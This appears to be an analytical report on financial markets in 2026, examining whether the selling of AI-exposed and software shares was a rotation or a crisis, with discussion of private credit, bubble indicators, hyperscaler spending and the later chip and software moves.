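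Indiscriminate selling is a separate complaint, because sellers can act freely and still fail to distinguish strong companies from weak ones. Rothschild & Co called February's falls "indiscriminate" and said the market treated threatened companies as "guilty until proven innocent". The plunge in trucking shares after a claim from a former karaoke company is a clear example.

Lending to software companies offers a more careful test. In the US, business development companies (BDCs) raise money from investors and lend it to mid-sized private firms. Some trade on the stock exchange, and they publish what they hold. MSCI's *Run Risk or Rational Repricing?* (2026) compared listed BDCs' share prices in the week after Anthropic announced its tools with the proportion of their loans that had gone to software companies. That proportion should have mattered if investors were weighing the risk from AI,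 but not if they were panicking about this kind of lending in general.

MSCI, which compiles indexes, estimated that a business development company (BDC) with only software loans would have done 13 percentage points worse than one with none. BDCs borrow about $1.20 for every dollar of their own, so a 1% loss on their loans costs their shareholders about 2.2%. After adjusting for this, MSCI estimated that investors had marked down the software loans by about 6%. It concluded that the selling showed "rational differentiation rather than indiscriminate flight".

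That conclusion goes a bit too far. In the first week of February an index of BDC shares fell by 4.6%, and software made up somewhat more than 20% of the average portfolio, according to Bloomberg. By MSCI's estimate, a 20% share would explain a fall of about 2.6%. BDCs would have lost the other two points or so however little they had lent to software makers. BIS researchers also disagree with each other. *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026) found that, since October, BDCs with many software loans had done about 5 points worse than those with few. *AI disruption in private credit* (2026), a BIS bulletin from July, concluded that investors had not priced software lending differently.

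Investors seem to have deliberately chosen which industries to sell, often for a sensible reason. They were much less careful about individual companies and how far a price should fall.

### The case for a wider crisis

Bank of America itself made some of the best arguments against reading the split as a rotation rather than a crisis. On 20 February its European equity strategists, who tend to be cautious, warned that "doubts around the AI revolution are emerging". According to Lichtenberg (2026), they cited almost no growth in US jobs over three months, investors who thought companies were overspending, the widest spreads on hyperscalers' bonds in three years, and trouble at the private credit manager Blue Owl. News the same day that the economy had grown more slowly than expected added to the concern.

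The growth figure was less bad than it looked. Adkins (2026) reports in *U.S. Weekly Update* that US output grew at an annual rate of 1.4% in the fourth quarter of 2025, below the 3.0% economists had expected. But the government had shut down for much of the autumn, and lower government spending took 0.9 points off the rate. Without that drop, growth would have been about 2.3%. Household spending slowed but still contributed 1.58 points, and private investment contributed more than in the previous quarter.

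The weakness in jobs is harder to dismiss. Employment had grown by only 0.1% in three months, and the strategists pointed out that job growth had also stalled near the ends of the bull markets of 2000 and 2007. January's gain of 130,000 jobs was better than expected, but not enough to offset the weak quarter. The strategists also saw a risk to the hyperscalers, because several of them get part of their revenue from advertising, and advertisers need consumers who have jobs.

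The rise in staples and utilities could be a sign of fear, since defensive shares usually lead when investors expect a recession. But such investors also sell industrials and materials, which rose in February too. The drop in the 10-year Treasury yield from 4.18% to about 4.04% in the middle of the month is similarly ambiguous. Investors buy government bonds when they are frightened, but also when low inflation figures lead them to expect interest rate cuts. Lower yields also make the steady dividends of utilities and landlords more attractive, so some of the gain that Hoedt attributed to hiding from AI may have been an ordinary effect of interest rates.

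Flows into cash and gold funds were mixed evidence of fear among investors. In the week to 11 February investors withdrew $25.83 billion from US money market funds, which are close to cash and usually take in money when people are scared. They put some of it back the following week. In the week to 25 February gold and other precious metals funds took in $5.57 billion, the most since October, so at least some investors were looking for protection by the end of the month.

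Weak financial shares are perhaps the most worrying sign in the stock market, because general crises tend to spread through the financial system. Hedge funds sold financials more than any other sector, and S&P Global's managers cut their net support for them from 56% to 26% in a month. This was partly because investors feared AI would hurt brokers, wealth managers and card companies, but also because they were worried about private credit.

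### Blue Owl's halt to redemptions

By the end of 2025, private credit funds had lent more than $500 billion to companies that sell software by subscription, up from almost $8 billion ten years earlier. These loans made up 19% of the funds' direct lending, according to BIS figures, so fears about software companies quickly spread to their lenders.

On 18 February Blue Owl announced that investors in one of its funds, Blue Owl Capital Corporation II, could no longer withdraw money every quarter. Bloomberg's *Blue Owl Halts Redemptions on Private Credit Retail Fund* (2026) reported that they would instead be paid back over time, as loans were repaid or sold. Many took this as the start of a run.

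A run can start even when the loans are fairly sound. Suppose a fund values its shares at $100 once a quarter, and bad news then cuts the real value of its loans to $94 a share. Anyone who withdraws at $100 leaves the loss to those who stay, so everyone has a reason to go first. These funds usually limit withdrawals to 5% of their assets per quarter, which prevents a fire sale but may also frighten investors who have to wait. According to MSCI, several of the largest funds had received requests above that limit at the end of 2025, and the pattern had "elements of a 'run'".

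Those requests came months before Anthropic released its tools, after the bankruptcies of the car lender Tricolor and the car-parts maker First Brands had made investors doubt how carefully private lenders checked their borrowers. Blue Owl had also tried in 2025 to merge its fund with a listed one, which would have left some investors with losses, and had stopped quarterly withdrawals in November, as Morningstar's *Blue Owl offers a harsh lesson for semiliquid fund investors* (2026) noted. In February it broke a promise to restart them. The AI scare made that news more frightening, but it can't have caused a halt that began in November.

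Blue Owl rejected the word "halt". In Alternative Credit Investor's *Blue Owl insists changes to OBDC II redemptions 'not halting' liquidity* (2026), the firm argued that the fund resembled a private fund with a limited life, and that its investors had always expected to get their capital back through a larger transaction. The argument has some merit. The fund agreed to sell $600 million of loans and planned to pay its shareholders about 30% of its net assets, according to *Private Credit* (2026), a note from the credit rating agency KBRA. That is six times what a 5% quarterly limit would have allowed in one quarter. But investors could no longer choose when to get the rest of their money.

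The price of the loans also seemed reassuring. Blue Owl sold $1.4 billion of loans from three funds at 99.7% of their face value, far from a distressed price. However, Bloomberg's *Blue Owl Sold Loans to Pensions, Own Insurance Asset Manager* (2026) reported that one of the four buyers was Kuvare, an insurance asset manager for which Blue Owl manages money. The other three were large public pension funds with no such tie, so the price deserves some weight. It still shows only what those particular loans were worth, and a seller that needs to reassure its investors has a strong reason to pick good ones.

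Blue Owl is better evidence of strain in private credit than of a general crisis. Software loans that banks had sold on to investors had also lost about 4% by 5 February, and during the month investors withdrew $2.2 billion from exchange-traded funds that hold bank loans. But they put $57 billion into bond funds of all kinds and $139 billion into equity funds, according to Buchbinder. In a credit crisis, they would probably have withdrawn money from those funds too.

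### Wide and narrow spreads

Bank of America's strategists reported that hyperscalers' bond spreads were at a three-year high, while S&P Global's *What Do Credit Default Swaps in the Technology Sector Signal* (2026) found that the cost of insuring technology companies' debt was near its lowest in a decade. Both can be right, because they covered different companies and used different measures.

The best evidence against a general crisis is that lenders were calm about companies in general. On 5 February, companies with good credit ratings paid on average 0.75 percentage points more to borrow than the US government, close to the smallest gap since the late 1990s. For companies with weak ratings the gap was 2.89 points, narrower than at least 90% of the readings on record, according to Cambridge Associates' *Should Credit Investors Be Concerned About Rising AI-Related Debt Issuance?* (2026).

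Hyperscalers were an exception. The fund manager Schroders (2026) found that their spreads were further above the market's than at any time in at least ten years, even excluding Oracle, the most indebted of them. The DESK's *Investor Demand* (2026) reported a gap of a little over 0.25 percentage points. MSCI's *Scenario Analysis* (2026) calculated that from late 2025, for the first time since 2006, hyperscalers' spreads stayed above those of the average company with a good credit rating.

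But 0.25 points is not much. On $10 billion of bonds it costs a company $25 million a year, and Amazon alone planned to spend $200 billion in 2026. Added to the average spread of 0.75 points, it makes a spread of about 1 point. Alphabet paid a smaller spread than that on the bonds it sold in the US in February, according to Axios' *Big Tech bets big on bonds* (2026), and even found buyers for a 100-year bond. The five largest hyperscalers had sold $45 billion of bonds in the US in under two months, almost half as much as in all of 2025. Buyers wanted a bit more interest to hold so much of the same companies' debt, but they weren't pricing in a default.

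S&P Global's narrow spreads come from indexes of technology companies with middling ratings, BBB and BB. Those indexes exclude most hyperscalers, which have much higher ratings of AA or AAA. S&P Global also described an unnamed "Company A", a large and heavily indebted provider of AI data centres that resembles Oracle. Insuring $10 million of its debt cost about $164,000 a year, or 1.64%, while the average for similarly rated companies was 0.68%. Lenders were much more worried about a company that had borrowed heavily to build than about technology companies in general.

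Low-rated companies threatened by AI also had to pay more to borrow, though the clearest figures come from the end of March. MSCI's *Agentic AI Widens Tech Spreads, but Hardware Holds Firm* (2026) found that credit spreads had widened since December for software makers and most of all for IT consultants, but had narrowed for semiconductor and hardware companies. Bond investors had thus separated the companies that AI might replace from those that supply it, much as stock investors had.

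## Warnings of asset bubbles in early 2026

Narrow credit spreads do not rule out a bubble, since they were also very narrow in the spring of 2007, a few months before credit markets seized up. Three days after the Dow's record, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) wrote that the technology giants' growing spending on AI had revived fears of a bubble. The prices of gold, silver and bitcoin had also just swung violently.

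### How to recognise a bubble

An asset is in a bubble when its price has risen far above what its future income can justify, and people keep buying because they expect to sell at an even higher price. A bubble is hard to prove in advance because nobody knows the future income. If AI eventually triples companies' profits, share prices that looked absurd in 2026 will have been reasonable.

One way around this is to ignore income and look only at how the price moves, as researchers did in the BIS's *Bubble conditions in US equities and gold?* (2025). Their test uses a simple model:

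Price today = ρ × price yesterday + a random change

If ρ is 1, the price moves at random, and past rises don't help predict the next one. If ρ is above 1, the rises get larger as the price climbs, which statisticians call explosive behaviour. The researchers repeated the test over periods of different lengths, all with the same end date. In late 2025 the S&P 500 and gold showed explosive behaviour at the same time, which had not happened in at least 50 years.

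Poor returns have usually followed high readings, but sometimes only much later. The test doesn't show when a bubble will burst, and it can't distinguish a mania from a boom that profits will later justify.

Jeremy Grantham, co-founder of the fund manager GMO, uses a different rule. *Valuing AI* (Grantham, 2026) defines a bubble as a price two standard deviations above its long-term trend, after inflation. GMO studied more than 300 such cases and found only a few, such as oil after 1970, in which the world had changed and the old trend no longer applied. By this rule the US stock market had been in a bubble for a long time, which makes the rule a poor guide to when to sell.

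Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and a former finance professor, looks for signs of a bubble in the behavior of investors and companies as well as in prices. Acadian's *We are Not in an AI Bubble* describes this approach, and Lamont applied it to early 2026 in an interview with Fortune (2026).

| Sign | What Lamont looks for | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overvaluation | Prices far above historical norms | Present |
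| Bubble beliefs | Many investors who think prices are too high but will rise further | Present |
| Inflows | Small investors piling in | Present |
| Issuance | Companies selling unusually large amounts of new shares | Absent |

Bank of America's November survey is an example of the second sign, since just over half of the fund managers thought AI shares were in a bubble, yet they held very little cash.

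Lamont gave the most weight to share issuance. Executives know their own companies best, so they should want to issue shares when the price is too high. More than 400 companies went public in 1999, whereas in the year before the interview US companies bought back about $1 trillion of their own shares. Lamont concluded that there was no bubble, or at least "not a bubble yet".

That puts a lot of trust in executives. US companies also bought back record amounts of shares in 2007, just before prices collapsed. The missing sign was also likely to appear soon, because OpenAI planned to go public late in 2026 and the investment firm Blackstone was preparing one of its largest batches of share sales. In June, shortly before the rocket company SpaceX went public, Lamont warned that "the season of chaos is at hand" (Fortune, 2026).

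### How expensive shares were

The Shiller CAPE ratio divides the price of shares by their average yearly earnings over the past ten years, adjusted for inflation. Lamont put it at 40 for the US market, compared with 45 at the 1999 peak and more than 90 in Japan in the late 1980s.

Averaging earnings over ten years keeps one unusually good year from making shares look cheap, but it also makes them look expensive when profits have grown quickly. If earnings have risen by 10% a year after inflation, the ten-year average is only about 68% of the latest figure, and a CAPE of 40 means a price of 27 times current earnings, compared with 40 times if earnings have been flat. Whether 40 is alarming therefore depends on whether recent profits will last.

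The market looked much worse relative to the country's yearly output. US shares were worth 226% of output, compared with 132% in 2001, according to *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* by Adrian and Gourinchas (2026), two senior officials at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The comparison exaggerates the change a little, because share prices had already been falling for a year by 2001. Companies had also become much more profitable since then. Adrian and Gourinchas estimated that US shares were overvalued by only about half as much as in the dot-com bubble.

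The BIS found that price-to-earnings ratios for the broad market were close to dot-com levels, while those of the big technology companies were comparatively lower. At the end of January, investors who swapped Microsoft for Walmart or Caterpillar paid more for each dollar of current profit, so the rotation was not simply a move from expensive shares to cheap ones.

### What $650 billion of spending has to earn

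Henderson reported that the four largest AI spenders planned about $650 billion in capital spending for 2026. With Oracle, the total was about $700 billion, roughly 70% more than in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

The revenue needed to pay for this can be roughly estimated by assuming that everything the four companies buy lasts five years, and that 50 cents of every dollar of extra revenue is left after electricity, staff and other running costs. This ignores taxes and interest.

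Yearly revenue needed = spending ÷ (years of use × margin) = $650 billion ÷ (5 × 0.5) = $260 billion

The companies would need $260 billion of extra revenue in each of the five years just to get their money back. If their shareholders wanted a return of 10% a year as well, the figure would be about $343 billion. Without that return, other assumptions give these results:

| Years of use | Margin of 30% | Margin of 50% | Margin of 70% |
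|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $722 billion | $433 billion | $310 billion |
| 5 | $433 billion | $260 billion | $186 billion |
| 8 | $271 billion | $163 billion | $116 billion |

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, a twentieth of the $260 billion, and its annualised revenue at the end of the year was only a little over $20 billion. But the data centres also run ordinary cloud services, and AI can earn money for Meta and Alphabet by making their advertising work better. Some of the spending goes on replacing old equipment, and the buildings last for decades.

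But the table covers only one year's spending. If the four companies spent $650 billion every year, after five years they would be paying for five years' worth of equipment at the same time, and would need $1.3 trillion of revenue a year at a 50% margin.

Reported profits also depend on how long companies expect the equipment to last, because they spread its cost over that period. Spread over five years, $650 billion of equipment costs $130 billion a year. If new chips make the old ones obsolete after three years, the annual cost rises to $217 billion and annual profits are $87 billion lower. Adrian and Gourinchas warned that frequent upgrades would squeeze margins in this way and force companies to borrow more. Part of the profit growth that makes AI share prices look reasonable therefore depends on an assumption about equipment life that nobody has tested for long.

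### Gold, silver and bitcoin

Gold and bitcoin pay no income, so the usual definition of a bubble is hard to apply to them. Their prices depend almost entirely on what the next buyer will pay. Silver has more industrial uses, but these uses don't explain its price in January.

Silver doubled in 2025 and gained more than 50% in January 2026. It then fell almost 30% in a single day at the end of the month, its largest one-day loss since the 1980s. Silver bought for $100 at the start of 2025 would have been worth about $300 at its peak and $210 after the crash, so the crash wiped out most of January's gain but none of 2025's.

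Gold's swings were smaller. It passed $5,000 an ounce for the first time in late January, briefly fell below $4,500 on 2 February and settled at $4,979.80 on 6 February. Professional investors remained optimistic after the crash, and fund managers in Bank of America's February survey expected, on average, that gold would reach $6,200, according to Baxter (2026), in *Why fund managers are ‘uber-bullish’ despite AI concerns*.

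Choe noted that investors had bought the metals as protection against political turmoil, government debt and a US stock market that critics called expensive. The crash came as Trump chose Kevin Warsh to lead the Federal Reserve, ending the uncertainty over the post. But this news was too minor to explain a 30% fall. The BIS's *Boom and bust of the recent silver and gold rush* (2026) attributed much of the crash to small investors and borrowed money.

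Some silver funds promise investors twice the metal's daily gain or loss. Such a fund holds $200 of silver for every $100 of its investors' money. If silver falls by 30%, the fund's holding drops to $140 and its investors' money to $40. To get back to two dollars of silver for each dollar of investors' money, the fund has to sell $60 of silver, more than 40% of what it has left, on a day when prices are already collapsing. Exchanges also demanded more collateral from people who had bet on silver with borrowed money, which probably forced many of those people to sell too.

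Bitcoin fell for longer, and by 5 February it was worth less than half its October record. The BIS saw the fall as part of the general move out of growth assets, and thought forced sales by people who had borrowed to buy bitcoin had made it worse.

Bitcoin's fall probably shared a cause with the selling of technology shares, because it fell with them and recovered with them on 6 February. The crash in metals followed the plunge in Microsoft's shares within days, but it had its own trigger and forced sellers. If fear of an AI bubble had been driving all these markets, gold should have risen when technology shares fell, since many people had bought it as insurance against such a fall.

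The assets had, however, risen in a similar way. BIS researchers found that small investors had supplied most of the recent inflows into both US share funds and gold funds, while institutions had sold US shares or kept their gold holdings steady. This pattern is typical of a bubble, and it means that losses in one market could force the same people to sell in another. John Rapley (UnHerd, 2026) suspected that crypto and private equity investors were already selling other holdings to cover their debts, but gave no figures.

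### The warnings

Few of the prominent warnings between January and March predicted a crash. Most described how much damage one would do.

The IMF's January *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) describes what could happen if AI raises productivity less than people hope. Companies would cut investment, AI shares would fall, the losses would spread to other shares, and households that felt poorer would spend less. Foreigners would lose money too, because they own more US shares than they did ten years ago. In an IMF scenario with a moderate fall in AI shares and tighter credit, world growth in 2026 is 0.4 percentage points below the main forecast of 3.3%, which would be a slowdown and not a global recession. A fall as large as the one after 2000 could do much more harm.

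At the Federal Reserve's meeting of 27 and 28 January, staff judged that "asset valuation pressures were elevated", according to the *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026). Some policymakers mentioned high AI share prices, the concentration of the market in a few companies, and rising debt. A few wanted to monitor data centres financed in private markets, where outsiders can see little. The staff also raised their forecast for economic growth, partly because financial conditions were supporting growth. High share prices are one of those conditions, so the higher forecast depended to some extent on prices the staff considered elevated.

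In January, Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, listed "elevated asset prices" among the hazards that markets underappreciated, as Towfighi reported. On 23 February, the day the Dow fell 822 points, he went further and told investors that high prices were no comfort and added to the risk, according to Pringle (2026), in *Jamie Dimon’s got some advice for investors riding high on asset prices*. The reasoning is that ordinary bad news can do more damage when prices are high.

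Dimon was at least as worried about lending. Bloomberg's *Dimon Sees Pre-Crisis Parallels as Rivals Do ‘Dumb Things’* (2026) reports that he compared current conditions with those of 2005 to 2007, when everybody was making money and banks rushed to make loans. JPMorgan competes with the lenders he criticised, but it also sees the loans it loses to them. Dimon admitted he did not know when the trouble would come or what would cause it, so later events could not easily prove his warning wrong.

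Grantham made the boldest claim, that the US market was in "a bubble within a bubble". The S&P 500 fell by about 25% between January and October 2022. Grantham told Fortune (2026) that this fall was an older bubble starting to burst, and that the arrival of ChatGPT then set off another. On this view, AI postponed the crash and will make it larger. That is possible, but a forecaster who had been wrong for three years would also have a motive to say it. The S&P 500 has almost doubled since October 2022, so anyone who sold then would come out ahead only after a very large crash.

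### The case against a bubble

The best argument against a bubble is that profits had grown along with prices. Many companies in the dot-com boom had never made a profit, whereas Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were among the most profitable companies in the world. This is why the IMF's estimate of overvaluation is half the dot-com figure.

The large technology companies could also pay for much of their spending with cash from their businesses. The Federal Reserve's staff noted that most technology companies had little debt and could afford to borrow more. The five largest spenders, including Oracle, invested roughly $410 billion in 2025. According to the BIS, hyperscalers sold just over $100 billion of bonds that year, equal to about a quarter of that investment, and some of those bonds may have replaced old ones.

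But this leaves out what the BIS calls "shadow borrowing". A separate company borrows from private credit funds to build a data centre, and a hyperscaler rents it under a long contract. This commits the hyperscaler to payments much as if it had borrowed the money itself, but most of the debt doesn't appear in its accounts. The hyperscalers' true debts were therefore higher than they looked, and outsiders couldn't tell by how much.

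Lamont accepted that the hyperscalers might be building too many data centres, but called their spending a "rational gamble", like drilling for oil, which can be a reasonable decision even if the well turns out to be dry. Overbuilding also doesn't prove that the shares are overpriced. But Lamont conceded that periods of very heavy capital spending have historically been bad times to buy shares.

Technology shares were also getting cheaper, which is unexpected while a bubble is inflating. Microsoft fell from 27 times earnings to about 25 between 29 January and 6 February, and UBS noted that software valuations had fallen sharply. Dan Ives, an analyst long enthusiastic about technology shares, called the selling a "generational opportunity" (Bove, 2026, *Investor Dan Ives says the tech selloff that has been spooking markets*).

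Chip shares also looked cheap by one measure. Bank of America's chip analysts, led by Vivek Arya, divided each company's price-to-earnings ratio by its expected growth rate, so a share at 30 times earnings scores 1 if analysts expect profits to grow by 30% a year. Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD scored about 1 or less, compared with between 1.5 and 2 for the S&P 500 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The tech stock free fall doesn’t make any sense*). This is weak evidence that the shares were cheap, because growth forecasts are usually too high in a bubble. Anyone who doubts that data-centre spending will last will also doubt these forecasts.

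Arya's team had a better point about supply. The companies doing the spending could not get enough electricity, land and memory chips to build as fast as they wanted, which limits how far they can overbuild, though not how much investors will pay for their shares.

### Too little profit, or too much disruption

Investors sold shares in companies spending on AI because it might earn too little, and shares in software makers because it might replace their products. Arya's team argued on 3 February that selling both made no sense because "both outcomes cannot occur at once". They reasoned that if AI is good enough to make existing software obsolete, customers will want more of it and the spending on data centres can't collapse. If the spending does collapse because AI earns too little, AI can't be much of a threat to software.

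Even if that is true, both groups of shares can fall at once, because a share price reflects an average of the outcomes that investors think possible. This could happen, for example, if investors had expected moderate success for AI and now thought disappointment and upheaval equally likely.

| Outcome | Value of a software share | Value of an AI spender's share |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate success | $100 | $100 |
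| AI disappoints | $110 | $60 |
| AI replaces much of today's software | $40 | $120 |
| Average of the last two | $75 | $90 |

The software share falls by 25% and the spender's by 10%, although the two companies don't both lose in either of the two new outcomes. Both shares can fall just because investors become less certain. Lichtenberg made a similar objection to Arya's note.

Both fears can also come true at once if AI is useful but cheap. Suppose a company pays $10 million a year for software and replaces it with AI tools that cost $2 million. Software makers lose $10 million of revenue, AI companies gain $2 million, and the customer keeps the other $8 million. At that rate, AI companies would have to replace $1.3 trillion a year of spending on software, services and staff to bring in the $260 billion calculated above. This outcome is more likely if many companies offer similar models,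 because prices then fall and customers get most of the benefit. If a few AI companies can charge nearly as much as the products they replace, the data centres pay for themselves and the losses fall mainly on software makers.

Bank of America's European strategists took a similar view in their note of 20 February, calling AI a "double-edged sword". According to Lichtenberg, analysts expected the earnings per share of the world's listed companies to grow by 17% a year for five years. The strategists objected that profit margins were already at record highs, and that past growth of more than 10% a year had started from low margins. The forecasts also assumed that profits from AI would add to existing profits rather than replace them.

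If profits grew by 17% a year, they would be 2.2 times as high after five years. Sales growing by 6% a year would be only 1.34 times as high, so profit margins would have to rise by almost two thirds, for example from 12% to nearly 20%. Share buybacks would reduce the rise needed. Companies as a group can hardly raise margins that much if much of AI companies' revenue comes at the expense of software makers, insurers and wealth managers, so the fear of disruption is also a reason to expect profits to fall short.

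Timing can also reconcile the two fears. A software maker's shares can fall on the day its customers get an alternative, while the companies spending on AI may wait years for revenue as their chips age. Bank of America's US strategists expected an "AI air pocket" later in 2026.

Arya's team at the bank recommended buying chip makers. Seventeen days later, the bank's European strategists cut them to underweight because AI suppliers' shares had never been so expensive relative to the rest of the market. Arya was probably right that replacing software takes a lot of chips. But even slower growth in spending could hurt suppliers if investors have priced their shares for rapid growth.

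### The comparison with 2000

If AI shares were in a bubble, the rotation might let it deflate gently, with other shares rising as technology shares fell. The obvious test of this idea is the dot-com crash, which also began with a rotation.

| Index | Record close in 2000 | Change during 2000 | Fall from record to October 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow | 14 January | −6% | −38% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 10 March | −39% | −78% |
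| S&P 500 | 24 March | −10% | −49% |

The order of events differed from 2000, when the Dow peaked eight weeks before the Nasdaq Composite. In February 2026 the Dow set records after growth shares had lagged for three months. The rotation that followed the Nasdaq's peak in 2000 more closely resembled that of 2026. On 16 March 2000, six days after the peak, the Dow rose by 499 points, its largest point gain up to that time, as investors bought banks and other old-economy shares. Over the full year, the Russell 1000 Value returned 7% and the Russell 1000 Growth lost 22%.

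So for most of that year, an observer could have described the dot-com crash as a healthy rotation. But the US economy went into recession in March 2001, and value shares lost about 6% in 2001 and 16% in 2002. Over the three years they lost 15%, compared with 56% for growth shares. Investors who had switched to value shares avoided most of the losses, although the market as a whole still fell.

One crash can't show that rotations usually end this way. Value shares also beat growth shares by a wide margin in 2022, but growth shares then recovered and led the market for nearly three years. The market's CAPE was somewhat lower in early 2026 than in 2000, and its leading companies were far more profitable. A rotation like February's could be part of a gentle deflation, the start of a crash or a pause in a boom, so it is poor evidence for any one of them.

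The size of the AI companies makes a gentle deflation harder. The Magnificent Seven made up nearly 35% of the S&P 500. If they fell by 20%, the other companies would have to rise by about 11% to keep the index level, and if they fell by half, the others would have to rise by 27%. In February the seven lost 7.3%. The others would have needed to gain almost 4% to make up for it, but they gained only about 2%.

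The other companies would also have to keep growing while AI spending shrank. According to Pringle, the hyperscalers' planned spending was worth about 2% of US output. Halving it would remove demand worth about 1% of output, less whatever they would have spent on imported equipment.

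## March to December 2026: how the split changed after February

At the end of February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the war soon influenced share prices more than AI did. Brent crude oil has since ranged from about $72 to $114 a barrel, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

In the first days of March investors bought US shares for safety, including some of the AI-threatened companies they had just been selling, as Rothschild & Co noted. US shares had trailed the rest of the world by 14% from the start of October to February. They may have looked safe in March because the US produces much of its own oil, while Europe and most of Asia import theirs. Software makers may have looked safe because they use little fuel.

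Software shares were a refuge only briefly. The software fund IGV had its worst quarter since the 2008 financial crisis, and on 10 April it closed at its lowest level since November 2023.

The return to US shares lasted longer. In Bank of America's February survey of European fund managers, those holding more European shares than their benchmark outnumbered those holding less by 35 percentage points. By May, those holding less were ahead by 4 points. For US shares, those holding less were ahead by 22 points in February, and those holding more were ahead by 20 points in May. Portfolio Adviser's *Record number of European fund managers rotate into US stocks* (2026) reported that this was one of the most extreme moves from Europe to the US since the bank's data began in 1999. The largest flows in February had been out of US funds and into European ones, so by this measure that part of the rotation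 had reversed within about three months.

### April: chip shares rise and software shares fall

In April the split spread to the technology sector itself, where chip makers' shares outperformed those of software makers. The PHLX Semiconductor Index rose for 18 trading days in a row, its longest run ever, and gained 47%, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026).

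On Thursday 23 April a large fund of chip shares, the VanEck Semiconductor ETF (SMH), rose 1.1% and IGV fell 5.8%, the widest one-day gap between them since at least late 2011. Company results were the immediate reason. Texas Instruments had forecast strong sales because of data-centre demand, and its shares jumped 19%. ServiceNow's results added to worries about AI, and its shares fell 18%, their worst day ever. Intel's shares rose 24% a day later, their best day since 1987.

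Kevin Shea, a strategist at BNY Wealth, called the divergence rational and found it hard to imagine software regaining its old valuation relative to chips. Jordan Klein of Mizuho Securities said that hoping for a software recovery had been "a disastrous trade". But IGV had already begun to recover, gaining more than 11% in the three trading days after its low, according to The Edge Singapore (2026). It was still above that low after the fall of 23 April.

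Chip shares did not look especially expensive. The PHLX index traded at 23 times expected earnings, the same as the Nasdaq-100, and a broad software index traded at 22 times. Since late January, analysts had raised their forecast for chip makers' profit growth in 2027 from 25.5% to 35%. Such forecasts are often too high in a boom, so they were weak reassurance.

Jonathan Krinsky, a chart analyst at the brokerage BTIG, wrote on 23 April that the rise was in "extreme/unsustainable territory" and that a reversal was close. The PHLX index closed at 10,078.57 that day and rose another 45% by 22 June. On 4 December it was 7% below its 23 April close. Krinsky was right that the rise was unsustainable, but an investor who bet on a fall as soon as he gave the warning would have lost heavily first.

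An early warning about demand also came on 28 April, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its targets for sales and new users, and a fund of chip shares fell nearly 3% in early trading. Investors soon went back to buying chip shares. Fortune (2026) reported that by 26 May, shares of semiconductor companies in the S&P 500 were up 38% for the year, while those of software and services companies were down 14%.

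### What took the Dow back above 50,000

On 14 May the Dow closed at 50,063.46, its first close above 50,000 since February. Suresh (2026), in *CSCO, NVDA, AMZN, CAT, AAPL, UNH*, credited five AI-related companies: Cisco, Nvidia, Amazon, Caterpillar and Apple. Cisco's shares rose more than 13% that day after its results far exceeded expectations. The sixth company in the title is the health insurer UnitedHealth, which had gained more than 45% since 6 February.

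UnitedHealth deserves more attention because its 45% gain added about 760 points to the Dow, if the divisor had not changed since February. Its shares cost about $400, judging by a Bank of America price target of $420 that was 5% above the latest close, so they had risen by about $124. At February's divisor, each dollar added 6.16 points to the index.

| Company | Change in share price, 6 February to mid-May | Effect on the Dow |
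|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | about +$124 | about +764 points |
| Amazon | about +$57 | about +350 points |
| Nvidia | about +$50 | about +308 points |
| Cisco | at most +$32 | at most +198 points |
| The other 26 members | about −$271 | about −1,670 points |
| All 30 | about −$8 | −52 points |

UnitedHealth, a health insurer, had added more points to the Dow than Amazon and Nvidia combined. The index was still slightly below its 6 February close because most of the other members had fallen, with Nike, IBM and Home Depot down the most. Over the whole period, gains in UnitedHealth and AI-related shares only made up for losses elsewhere, although AI-related shares led the Dow on 14 May.

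Later share prices fit poorly with the idea that investors had moved from AI into the old economy. Three months after the Dow first closed above 50,000, several of its AI-related members were well up and most of the rest were down. Amazon had gained 27% since the day its shares fell over its plan to spend $200 billion.

The pattern changed again on Thursday 4 June, when the Dow rose 874 points, or 1.7%, to a record. Banks and small companies led, with the Russell 2000 up 1.4%, while the Nasdaq Composite slipped 0.1%. The split resembled February's, but the Associated Press's *The Dow leaps to a record as oil prices ease* (2026) attributed the rally to cheaper oil and lower bond yields. Brent crude fell 2.8% that day as investors hoped that Iran and the US would agree to reopen the Strait of Hormuz to tankers. Cheaper oil and lower interest rates help banks and small manufacturers regardless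 of how investors view AI.

### Caterpillar's data-centre business

Caterpillar accounted for about 961 of the 1,000 points the Dow gained between 51,000 and 52,000, and the other 29 companies together added about 39. Each $1 rise in a company's share price adds 6.16 points to the index, so Caterpillar's contribution corresponds to a rise of about $156 in its share price.

S&P classifies Caterpillar, best known for excavators and bulldozers, as an industrial company. But data centres use its generators as backup for power cuts, and some use them as their main supply when a grid connection would take too long. Suresh attributed strong demand for Caterpillar's power equipment mainly to the AI boom.

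A business like this can affect a share price far more than its size suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machinery maker earns a quarter of its profit from data centres. Investors pay 20 times earnings for the ordinary business and 60 times for the data-centre business, because they expect it to grow quickly. For every $1 of profit, the ordinary business is worth 0.75 × 20 = $15 and the data-centre business is worth 0.25 × 60 = $15. The share therefore trades at 30 times earnings, and half of its value depends on AI. If investors then decide that the data-centre business is also worth only 20 times earnings, the share falls by a third even though profit has not changed.

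Analysts can't tell from sector indexes why investors bought a stock. When Caterpillar rises, it lifts both the industrial sector and the Dow, which looks like money leaving technology for the old economy. Some of the buyers may have wanted to make that move, but others bought Caterpillar because it is an AI supplier.

A record in the Dow is weak evidence of whether investors are avoiding AI, at least when Caterpillar's shares drive it, and this was already true on 6 February.

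### June and July: the chip rally ends

The PHLX index reached its record close of 14,634.72 on Monday 22 June, more than double its level at the end of 2025. That Friday, the software fund IGV rose almost 4% while the chip fund SMH fell, a gap of nearly six percentage points, according to Webull (2026). It was one of software's best days of the year relative to chips.

In July the PHLX index lost 20.6%. Morningstar's *As Chip Stocks Sell Off, Hints of a Rotation Into Software* (2026) described investors returning to software because its shares had become cheap while profits were still growing. February's trade partly reversed, as AI suppliers fell and companies threatened by AI recovered.

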